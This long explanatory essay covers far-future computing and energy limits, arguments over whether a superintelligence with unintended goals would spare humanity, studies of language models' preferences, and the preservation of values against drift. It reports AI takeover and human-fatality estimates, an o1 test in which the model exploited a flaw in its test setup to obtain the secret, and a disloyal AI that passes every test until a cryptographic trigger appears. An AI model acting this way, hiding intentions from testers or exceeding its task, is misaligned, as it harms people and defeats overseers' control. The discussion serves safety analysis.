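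Krauss and Starkman also think the plan fails in any universe that expands for ever. A sleeping society needs an alarm clock, which uses some energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. A society with finite memory must also erase old memories to make room for new ones, which uses energy each time. It could avoid this by reshuffling the same data for ever, but they don't consider that life. The memory argument assumes that storage is limited. Dyson had suggested storing memories in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which observers could measure to more digits as the universe expanded. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), he later argued that analog computers could save the core of his scheme, though not the original version if the expansion keeps accelerating.

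Even on the pessimistic view, Krauss and Starkman estimate that the physical limits they describe would allow a civilisation to last more than 10^50 years.

### The argument for sleeping until the sky is colder

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation with a finite store of energy would get the most from it by waiting until the very distant future to use it. They call their proposal the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer.

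The argument for waiting starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is proportional to temperature. On this argument, a computer can most efficiently dump its waste heat into the coldest thing available, which will be the background radiation. Cooling the computer below that temperature would not help, because pumping heat into warmer surroundings takes work. But the background radiation cools as space expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its minimum of 2.67 × 10^-30 K. A joule will then be enough for about 10^30 times as many erasures as it is today. By this reckoning, the mass of Earth alone, used then, would allow more computing than the observable universe would now.

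A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore take control of its resources early, leave machines to guard them, and sleep. If its members ran as software, they could pause themselves and not experience the wait. Sandberg and colleagues suggested that we may see no aliens because the older civilisations are already asleep.

The engineering limits they describe make the gain much smaller than 10^30. At 10^-30 K, a civilisation spread over a supercluster, a very large group of galaxies, would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. Below about 10^-8 K, errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling does not prevent. The design they call more realistic runs at 10^-8 K on about the power of a large present-day power station, and makes 10^93 erasures over 5.7 × 10^44 years. That is about 270 million times as many as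 the same energy would allow at today's background temperature. The sky will cool to 10^-8 K in about 270 billion years.

### Why the wait gains nothing yet

Bennett and colleagues accept the Landauer limit but reject the conclusion that waiting for the universe to cool would allow more computation. They argue that erasing one bit uses up one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the universe. Negentropy is the difference between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have with the same energy.

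For example, an ideal engine running between a kilogram of water at 90 °C and another at 10 °C could drive a machine that erases bits, and put the entropy from those bits into the cooler water. The engine could run until both were at 50 °C, when the water's entropy would have risen enough to account for about 7 × 10^24 erasures. Mixing the water directly would raise its entropy by the same amount without erasing any bits. The number of erasures depends only on how far the water started from equilibrium, so waiting for colder surroundings would not increase it.

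Bennett and colleagues say the aestivation argument wrongly assumes that stores of energy can supply work but can't absorb entropy. If all stores were like that, all entropy would have to go into the sky, and the sky's temperature would determine how much energy each erasure needed. They model such a store and find that waiting does help in that case. But the real universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium and can absorb huge amounts of entropy. Sandberg and colleagues had noted that things other than energy can be used for erasures, but presumed that someone would have to do work to make them unless they occurred naturally. Bennett and colleagues think they occur naturally almost everywhere.

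The colder future still offers something, and computing now need not sacrifice it. If a civilisation puts its waste entropy into matter it controls, the energy stays there too. Eventually all this matter will reach a single temperature, and the civilisation will own a uniformly warm store under a cooling sky. Only then does patience pay. If the store has temperature T_R and heat capacity C, and the sky has temperature T, the difference between them can pay for

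N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

erasures. With a store at 300 K, waiting for the sky to cool from 3 K to 0.03 K would multiply N by about 106. A civilisation that used the difference at 3 K, and then exploited each small further drop as it came, would gain almost nothing from the later drops. Each yields erasures in proportion to its square, so if the civilisation acts twice as often, each round yields a quarter as much.

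Even at that stage, a civilisation could avoid waiting if it still had matter left to claim. It could use some of that matter to build an insulated box, trap background radiation inside, and run an engine between the box and the warm store. The entropy would stay in the box, where the civilisation could still recover what it had put there. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has a reason to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to equilibrium.

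Their reply is strongest for the present universe, where temperature differences are plentiful. It is less secure for the far future, because their model treats the background radiation as a limitless place to dump heat. They warn that a realistic account of how that radiation thins might overturn both their argument and the one they criticise.

### Gathering early

A civilisation can collect resources now and delay computing. Stars radiate light into cold space, where the energy soon becomes too dilute to use. Bennett and colleagues' argument is a reason to stop such losses as soon as possible, whether the civilisation means to compute now or later. It also counts against the simple solar swarm, which radiates its waste heat into space at 300 K and so loses the later bonus.

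How much the lost starlight matters depends on how else the civilisation could get energy from a star. If it could get energy by dropping matter into black holes, Ord's figures imply that it would lose little by letting the stars burn for a while. If it could only fuse hydrogen, the loss would matter more. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star like the Sun gives off about 0.07 percent of its mass as light over its lifetime, a little over a tenth of what fusing all its hydrogen would release. A delay of 100 million years would waste only about 1 percent of a Sun-like star's light, compared with the 2 percent of galaxies that cosmic expansion would carry out of reach in the same time. A delay of a thousand years would waste about one part in ten million of the light.

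Anyone who wanted to gather matter from distant galaxies in one place would have a firmer deadline, because expansion will eventually cut the clusters off from one another. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation spreading at nearly the speed of light could send home about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster. The journeys would use up 92 percent of the mass it could reach. If dark matter and thin gas could not serve as fuel, it could send home about a hundredth as much. Someone who wanted happy minds and didn't care where they lived would do better not to move the matter.

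Storing resources is also risky because machines can fail, and an owner who doubts that the store will survive has a reason to use it sooner. Sandberg and colleagues think that slowly adding backup copies could give a system some chance of lasting indefinitely, at least until matter decays. Bennett and colleagues' result makes it easier to choose between computing now and waiting, because a civilisation that kept its waste heat could start computing at once and still use the stored heat later.

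## Would an AI with other goals leave anything for people?

Suppose a superintelligence controls the solar system and has goals that nobody meant to give it. Those goals require energy and matter, including some that people need to live, though the superintelligence doesn't hate people.

An AI would have to give up very little energy to spare people. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sky, so an AI that built a Dyson swarm and left a gap for the planet would give up that share of the Sun's output. Keeping people in shelters could take even less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts of food energy, or 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output. Growing the food would take more, but even all the energy humanity uses today is less than 10^-13 of that output.

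For an AI that wanted other galaxies, avoiding delay would matter more than keeping the Sun. Roughly one in every five billion reachable galaxies passes out of range each year, so a month's delay would lose a fraction of about 1.7 × 10^-11 of them. The Sun is one of perhaps 4 × 10^20 stars within reach. On these figures, the AI would lose more by waiting a thousandth of a second than by giving up the Sun permanently.

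### A low price with no reason to pay it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, thinks numbers like these don't show that it would spare Earth. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it. He might pay $77 for a cookie, but only if he wanted the cookie. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he would buy about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number he could choose from.

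The comparison is meant to rebut only the claim that people would be safe from an indifferent AI because the solar system is large. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI could easily keep humanity alive if that were one of its goals.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They note that most people could easily spare enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but don't. An AI would give people 800 gigawatts only if it preferred that to every other use of the power. Leaving a gap in the swarm would also take some effort. Collectors inside Earth's orbit would circle the Sun faster than Earth does, so the gap would drift out of line with Earth unless machines kept adjusting it. The machines would also have to direct the collectors'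 waste heat away from Earth.

All of this assumes that the AI always has a use for more energy. An AI whose goals could be fully satisfied might take a few gigawatts and stop. Yudkowsky replies that an AI with a hundred goals would probably have at least one that it could always advance a little further with more energy. He also argues that companies will keep training AI to be persistent, because persistent systems solve harder problems and make more money. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which in a 2024 security test had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test equipment, started a new copy of the program, and had it print the secret the model was supposed to steal. This is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, and a system can be persistent without wanting unlimited resources. But if there were many superintelligences, one with unlimited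 wants would be enough to use up the sunlight, unless the others stopped it.

### Buying the sunlight

People might hope to get what they need by trading with AI. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example. A person can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. The person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person has used 10,000 joules to get two hamburgers that would have taken 20,000 to make, and the AI has used 10 joules to get a video that would have taken 20.

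But if the AI took the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos. Ricardo's law covers only the choice between trading and leaving each other alone, so it doesn't show whether the AI would gain more by theft. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, many of which went to glue factories after cars arrived because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

Trade would protect people only while they had something that the AI could neither take nor make itself with fewer resources. It might protect them from an early AI that still depended on human power stations and chip factories. It would not protect them from a superintelligence that controlled the solar system, unless someone else wanted people kept alive and could offer the superintelligence something in return.

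### Soares and Christiano

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives further reasons why an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. Living things contain energy, and burning them would let the AI do everything else slightly sooner. Soares recalls, without rechecking, that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. He also argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that the AI would find it easier to kill them than to police them.

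Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that the gains are too small to settle the matter. By Soares's figure, burning the whole biosphere would yield as much energy as the Sun emits in less than a thousandth of a second, so it would be worthwhile only before the AI had much equipment in space. Christiano guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by a billionth to a trillionth. He thought a powerful AI could protect itself from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant added that several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

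Christiano argued that with so little at stake, even a very weak preference about people would decide the outcome. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humanity spends more than that on many minor causes, including honouring gods that the people paying are fairly sure don't exist. He thought an AI's preferences would probably be messy, like people's, and saw no good reason to be confident that it would not care about people at all.

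Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, but he objected to an estimate of 99 percent. He also thought pure indifference was not the most likely cause. Rival AIs might seize resources from people to win a war with each other. A weak AI might kill people to gain control, or an AI might have a particular plan for Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre.

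Soares conceded that an AI was moderately likely to care slightly about something like people, and he did not confidently rule out a small future for humanity on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer". But he would not count a redesigned copy of humanity as survival, and he thought the question mattered little next to the loss of the cosmic endowment. Another participant objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies. Soares suspected that these people would change their minds if they thought about it longer.

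### The cost of slowing down

An AI that wanted to keep people alive while its industry grew would have to limit that industry on Earth, because nearly all the energy it uses ends up as heat. If energy use grew about ten-thousandfold, it would release roughly as much heat as the sunlight Earth intercepts, and the planet would become uninhabitable well before that. The AI could move its factories into space early or put people in shelters, but either would take time. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thought this kind of environmental ruin was a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson swarm.

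Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in 2025, also puts the delay at probably less than a month. Greenblatt thinks even preserving Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources.

Whether an AI would accept that loss depends on how much it cares about people. A sceptical reader replied to Greenblatt with the example of an AI that counts each killing as −1 point and each star it uses as +1,000. This AI would give up eight million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people, but it would delay for less than an hour to save them, because with 4 × 10^20 stars within reach, a year's delay would lose it 8 × 10^13 points. To accept a month's delay, it would have to care roughly 800 times as much. The calculation assumes that the AI's values are linear. If they saturate, it would lose much less by waiting.

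Greenblatt describes several other ways an AI's slight concern for people might fail to protect them. The AI might be impatient and care more about a month now than about distant galaxies. Several AIs might be in an industrial race that they can't agree to slow down, and any that paused to protect people would fall behind. Or the AI might never get round to protecting people, just as people and organisations often fail to do easy things they care about only slightly.

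Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent, and the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20 percent. Together, these give roughly a 70 percent chance that such a motive would exist and be enough (0.85 × 0.8). He also sees a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. Even a strong motive might not prevent deaths during the takeover. Across all causes, he estimates that a takeover would kill on average about half of the people alive at the time, with a 25 percent chance of killing everyone. He counts drastically altering someone against their will as killing them.

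These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. In the discussion under Soares's post, he had first given a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and later lowered it to about 20 percent. The reader who proposed the points system put the chance that the AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 percent, compared with Greenblatt's 85 percent. The reader's main reason is that an AI that had learnt to care about people in a way they would welcome would probably not have taken over.

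### What slight concern might preserve

Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, much of it about how people should treat each other. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) argues that this training, or partly successful attempts to teach an AI good values, might leave an AI with a little concern for humanity. The essay compares this to the concern people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most would not want to die out if saving it were safe and took very few resources.

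One reader objected that humans have driven many species extinct and treated indigenous peoples badly. The essay had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that the species now in danger are the ones that are costly to preserve, and that farm animals suffer because people make use of them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would not have that reason to mistreat them. The reader also mentioned that Jeff Bezos had paid to raise Apollo 11's engines from the ocean floor for a museum. Very rich people pay for things they care about a little, but the beneficiaries don't get to choose what they receive.

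Yudkowsky and Soares develop this last point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever its training data mentions, but suppose that it spends a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, so humanity would end as soon as someone wished for that. It might keep people apart so that they couldn't harm each other, but let most of them ruin their own minds with careless wishes. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, or hold everyone to the moral standards of the 2020s for ever.

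An AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even keen conservationists might remove malaria-carrying mosquitoes and flesh-eating larvae from nature if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might alter it first. Soares had this in mind when he refused to count a redesigned humanity as survival.

A commenter on Soares's post describes a motive that might avoid some of these problems. An AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of any being that already exists, much as many moral codes tell people to leave others alone. Such an AI would not want to create humans if none existed, or to change existing humans into a version it preferred. It would protect octopus people just as well. It would still have to decide which beings count and what counts as interfering with them, but it would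 not have to work out what is good for people. This rule seems easier to learn than the full set of human values, but nobody has shown that training produces it or that it would last as the AI changed itself.

### Who might be watching

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if it thought someone else cared about them. Christiano suggests that in a large enough universe, humans elsewhere who had kept control of their own AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and give resources to the ones that treated people kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to treat people kindly.

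Even a very small chance of being tested could outweigh the loss from a month's delay. If an AI thinks there is one chance in a million that someone is testing it, and that passing would earn it a thousandth of a universe's resources, its expected gain is a billionth of a universe's resources. That is about 60 times what it would lose by delaying a month.

But the argument requires somebody willing to reward an AI for sparing people. The reader who disagreed with Greenblatt expects that if humanity loses control here, it loses control nearly everywhere, which would leave few human survivors with anything to offer. Greenblatt answers that a tiny fraction of such civilisations would be enough if they gave a non-trivial share of what they have. He also says some other party might reward an AI for harming people, as part of a threat, though he finds it hard to see why anyone would want this.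 And an AI might not take such arguments seriously until people were already dead.

An AI might also keep people in order to trade them to aliens later. By Hanson and colleagues' estimates, it would probably have to wait hundreds of millions of years to meet any. The aliens would also have to want humans in particular, and not be just as happy with a trillion contented beings of some other kind. Even then, the AI could store scans of people's brains instead of keeping them alive. Soares considers such a sale plausible, but doesn't think it is what people have in mind when they ask why an AI would kill them.

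### A small share for ever

If an AI did have the right kind of slight concern, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that people would survive and live very well on a tiny share of the cosmic endowment. At technological maturity, good medicine, safety and government would take little matter or computing power, so the AIs could provide them all within that share. The only limit on people would be the size of their share. They could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, because that would take more matter than they had. In the very distant future, when energy runs short everywhere, their small store would support fewer or shorter lives than a larger one could.

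One reader called this outcome fragile, because slightly less concern for people would mean extinction and slightly more would mean real power-sharing. The range of concern that leads to this outcome may be wider than that suggests. If sparing people would delay the AI by a month, it would spare them if it cared enough to give up more than about 2 × 10^-11 of its resources, provided that nothing else goes wrong. If it cared enough to give up as much as a thousandth, people would still have almost nothing compared with the AI. The two figures differ by a factor of about 60 million. Nobody knows how likely an AI's concern is to fall between them.

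How bad this outcome would be depends on what people want. If they kept only the solar system, they would have one star out of 4 × 10^20. Someone with saturating values might hardly notice the loss, and would have avoided the disaster they feared. Someone with linear values would have lost almost everything, a point *Beyond Existential Risk* makes with a comparison to the giant panda. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a waste of a universe for humanity to live in a terrarium when it could have filled the stars with life. They care about other kinds of minds too, but in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* they say they don't expect an AI's own civilisation to make up for the loss.

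The essay also argues that this loss would be unnecessary. If humanity waited a thousand years to build superintelligence, about one reachable galaxy in five million would pass out of range. Building it now could leave humanity with almost none of the reachable galaxies. The comparison assumes that the world could enforce such a wait, and it gives little weight to people alive today who hope that AI will extend their lives.

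### Preferences of current models

The dispute over slight concern might seem to be one that experiments could settle. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether 23 language models had consistent preferences about the state of the world. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, from a set of 500, and asked which it preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in reverse order, and then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

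P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. If the averages differ by the size of the square root, the model picks the better outcome about 84 percent of the time. This formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The largest models also rarely went in circles: fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples had the model preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x.

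Mazeika and colleagues measured how AI models valued lives by asking about different numbers of people from different countries. For each country, they fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where U is the utility a model assigned to N people. The curves imply that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Using the same method, they found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, most larger models disfavored outcomes that would give an AI coercive power.

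On the logarithmic curve behind these exchange rates, saving ten people instead of one adds as much utility as saving a billion instead of 100 million, so the curve is a poor guide to what a model would do if billions of lives were at stake. The rates are also meaningful only if the model's preferences are consistent in size as well as order. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of consistency. For example, if a model says that someone would pay $10 for one item and $6 for another, it should also say that they would pay $4 to swap the second for the first. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. The models were estimating a person's preferences rather than expressing their own, so the result suggests, but doesn't show, that the exchange rates have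 the same problem.

The wording of a prompt also affects models' moral answers. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several. The earlier prompt asked for advice, listed the answers in a fixed order, and referred to the scenario by name instead of describing it. Once the new study removed these features, GPT-4o favoured pulling the lever in 99 to 100 percent of its answers, and all four OpenAI models gave the same verdict. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) likewise found inconsistent moral preferences when it asked models the same questions in several ways.

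A model's preferences can also be stable without affecting its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models and got consistent rankings, including rankings of lives saved by nationality and religion. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. If the rankings worked as goals, the models should have written better for outcomes they ranked highly, but blind judges preferred that work only 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect, while telling the models to try hard improved the work in 25 of them.

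The models did write worse when the prize went to a plainly harmful cause, so what happens to others can affect their work. Zhou and Ackerman also describe another group's finding that models' preferences do match the advice they give about donations. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty describe its later actions much better than the preferences it states. Researchers might learn more about how models value lives from decisions with consequences than from asking them which of two outcomes they prefer.

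These results give some support to both sides of the argument about slight concern. Training on human writing does leave models with rankings of human lives, which fits Christiano's expectation that an AI would have some preference about people. The rankings include some that no developer intended, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about distorted concern. But none of these models could choose between sparing people and using the Sun for something else, as a superintelligence that had taken over could. The developers of that superintelligence would also have already failed to give it the goals they wanted, so we could learn little about it even from a model that valued every life equally in these tests.

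## Can a set of values be preserved for millions of years?

Value drift is unintended change over time in the goals of an agent or institution. An AI that spared people because it cared about them slightly would protect them only while it kept caring. A government that sent out probes to build happy societies would likewise depend on the probes to keep following their orders. If nobody can prevent value drift, today's choices about how to use the stars may matter little, because other choices will eventually replace them.

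*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to keep an institution's values from drifting for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The paper claims only that someone could build an institution this stable, not that anyone will or should.

### Two definitions of lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of civilisation as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities having more than a trivial chance. In global value lock-in, that feature is the values of those in power. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They use the term "lock-in" for anything that lasts at least millions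 of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) instead defines lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Suppose an immortal dictator rules the world and could free everyone tomorrow, but never will. On Ord's definition, it is unclear whether anything is locked in, because the dictator still has the power to change it. On Finnveden and colleagues' definition, lock-in happened when it became very unlikely that the dictator would free everyone. They avoid Ord's definition because it requires judging what each agent is able to do, which is difficult for an AI whose builders made it dislike certain changes. They admit that a drawback of their own definition is that it treats a ruler who rashly commits to their first idea in the same way as a society that is open to new arguments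 but has already thought for so long that it probably won't change its mind.

MacAskill adopts their definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and points out that lock-in doesn't require anything to stay fixed. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its system of government might change a great deal over the centuries, but which country won could still affect how good the distant future turned out to be.

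### Storing values in minds

The Bible has influenced people for two thousand years, but nobody can ask its authors what they think about a new technology, and they didn't write down enough for us to work it out. Finnveden and colleagues think a mind would be a much better record than a text. With whole-brain emulation, an institution could store emulations of its founders and consult them. Without it, the founders could discuss difficult cases at length with an AI until it understood what they wanted, and the institution could store and consult the AI.

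The institution would need to keep copies. Suppose it has ten in different places, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, and replaces any that fail every year. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. Over a billion years, this adds up to about one in 100 billion. Nearly all of this safety comes from replacing failed copies. If the institution never replaced any, the chance that at least one of the ten would remain after a thousand years would be about 0.04 percent.

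Multiplying the ten probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the loss of one copy doesn't make the loss of another more likely. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one city. Hard drives of the same type might all lose their magnetism at about the same age, and a faulty software update could damage every copy that installed it. An enemy would try to destroy all the copies at once. If an event that happened once in a million years could destroy all ten copies, the yearly risk would be 10^-6, which is 100 trillion times the figure for independent failures. Adding an eleventh copy would not help unless it was somewhere the event couldn't reach. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if the copies were spread across the world, only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

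Smaller errors, such as flipped bits, also accumulate. In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden based his answer on an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10^-11 per bit per day. At that rate, a single bit would have only a 0.4 percent chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. If the computer kept three copies of each bit and reset them every day to the majority value, the petabyte would still accumulate about two million errors. With five copies, the chance of no errors would be 99.99 percent. Keeping all five copies at each of five sites, to guard against local accidents, would take 25 times the original storage.

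The reader worried that a civilisation that used 96 percent of its storage for backups might lose out to rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need this much protection, such as the minds of the main decision-makers.

Running a mind without errors is harder than storing one, because each step depends on the one before. The standard solution is to do every part of the calculation on several machines and pass on the most common result. The number of machines needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of 10^24 steps needs about twice as much hardware per step as one of 10^12.

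### Why a perfect copy could still drift

Error correction makes a computer follow its program exactly, but the program can still learn something that changes its goals, and an AI that runs an institution has to keep learning. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and Finnveden and colleagues say the same may be true of AGI. If so, the institution couldn't protect the AI's goals simply by keeping them in a separate file that learning never changed.

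The concepts used to state a goal can also change. An AI whose job is to protect people has to decide what counts as a person. It might reasonably revise its answer after meeting its first digital people, and whoever wrote the goal might have disagreed.

The AI would also need to have the right goals. Nobody yet knows how to reliably make an AI pursue the goals its builders intend, a problem known as alignment. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution that already ruled the world would face an easier version of it. The institution could use human-level AI instead of superintelligence. It could also ban rival systems, which would give it time for slow and expensive methods, such as studying an AI's internal workings closely. The founders might also accept an AI whose goals only roughly matched their own, because they would otherwise have to pass control to many generations of descendants,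 with some of their values lost at each step.

One reader saw a tension between this argument and the common fear that alignment will fail. Finnveden answered that most people with that fear accept that alignment is possible in principle, and doubt only that developers will manage it in time. If developers don't, the likely result is a world ruled by AI with unintended goals. That AI would also learn new things and build successors, so it might have to find a way to keep its own goals from drifting.

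### What further training does to current models

Experiments on language models show that later training can easily weaken values learned earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) took models that already had values from earlier training and trained them on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Every model then did worse on tests of those values, and attempts to get harmful answers succeeded between 20 and 60 percent of the time, up from about 2 percent. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 examples from the earlier safety training, the rate returned to about 2 percent and most of the other losses disappeared.

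When a model learns its values also matters. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' opinions on topics such as immigration while the models learned first to imitate example answers and then to give the kinds of answers that raters preferred. Most of the change came very early in the first stage, when one small model's average probability of taking a neutral position shifted by 38 percentage points. In the second stage, several training methods moved opinions on immigration by at most 18 points. This could mean that early values are hard to change, or only that the later training did not push against them.

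*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports teaching values early. It reports that training a model for a new purpose routinely erases earlier behaviour, including safety behaviour, but that the behaviour lasts better if the first and longest stage of training included some of the relevant data. Its models had at most a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. In its chemistry experiment, models that had learned their values from the beginning kept higher scores on the tests of values but were no better at resisting harmful requests.

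These results are evidence against the hope that a model's values are stored separately from the rest of it, at least for current models. They are weaker evidence about what a well-funded and careful institution could achieve, since a small amount of the original safety data undid most of the damage.

### Checking an AI against its original

Finnveden and colleagues accept that the values of individual AI systems might drift, and describe an institution that would notice when this happened. In difficult cases, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask it to decide. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

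The fresh copy would still have to learn enough about a changed world to understand the case, and that might alter its values too. The institution could start several copies and give them the same facts and arguments in different orders. If their decisions depended on the order, something other than the original values would be influencing them. The institution could also summarise a well-informed copy's conclusion for a copy that knew less. If the second copy was sure that the conclusion broke a rule it had never wanted broken, the first copy's values had probably drifted.

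Voting among copies would correct random drift. If each of five copies has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong on some question, the chance that at least three go wrong at once is about one in 100,000. But an argument persuasive enough to mislead one copy will probably mislead the others too, and then they will all vote for the same wrong answer.

An experiment with current models found both kinds of change. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained models to write computer code, then asked them the same questions repeatedly to see how stable their ratings were. A measure of stability fell by 60 percent on average in models trained on harmless code, and by 75 percent in models trained on code with security flaws. After the harmless training, ratings mostly moved by a single point around a stable value, so combining the answers of several copies should recover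 the original. After training on the flawed code, the models more often gave a substantially different answer, so this method would be less reliable.

The institution could also test its AI systems regularly in simulated emergencies. An AI that had turned against the institution might behave well whenever it suspected a test, so the testers would need to be at least as capable as the AI. Even capable testers could not fake some situations. For example, multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be beyond any available computer. A disloyal AI could wait to act against the institution until someone showed it the two primes that give a particular product. Testers could not find those primes, so the AI would pass every test. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that other systems should supervise an AI whenever it meets something this unusual, or look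 for the plan in its internal workings.

That kind of supervision requires one AI to understand another. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that when models learned new kinds of reasoning task by trial and error, with an automatic check on their answers, their language drifted away from where it had started. Identical copies trained on the same task drifted in different directions and became harder for each other to read. A fresh copy might therefore struggle to follow the reasoning of one that had spent years learning. The paper also proves that developers can't limit this drift during such training without limiting how well the model does at the task. An institution that cared more about stability than performance could accept that limit.

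It could also reset most of its AI systems after each job. A system doing long-term research would need to remember more, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject could review each of its designs. If AI systems can have experiences, constantly resetting and testing them might be very wrong. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this but set the question aside, partly because they also want to know what an unscrupulous group could do.

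### Refusing to consider an argument

If some argument unsettled every copy, the institution could refuse to consider it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from the others. When a decision couldn't wait, the institution would choose a safe option, even if it wasn't the best one. A more cautious institution would stop investigating new philosophical ideas, and might stop everyone else from doing so. Its values could then survive even if they were incoherent, because nobody would be allowed to do the work that could reveal the incoherence.

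An institution that protected its values this way would have to end philosophy. It might also have to prevent new inventions, because they raise questions that its founders never considered. If it did this before it could leave Earth, it would eventually die there, because the ageing Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in one or two billion years. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would go so far. But if careful reflection tends to lead everyone to similar values, only institutions that refuse to reflect could preserve very different ones.

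Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI and philosophy, doubted in the discussion that even refusal would work. He imagined a civilisation committed to creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new kind of hedonium would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the AI systems share the flaw in reasoning that makes it convincing, so they can't correct the mistake by checking each other. The civilisation fills its galaxies with the new design, which is actually the best way to produce something other than pleasure.

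The civilisation might try to avoid this by committing to one exact design of hedonium. But that design could be poor, and a bad argument could still mislead it about how to make more hedonium. Dai also couldn't see how anyone would build a filter that recognised every misleading argument. Finnveden's answer was to be "unreasonably conservative" by having most AI systems do narrow jobs, a few work on technology, and none do anything that looked like ethics. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai replied that technology often can't advance safely without answers to philosophical questions, so technology and philosophy may be hard to separate.

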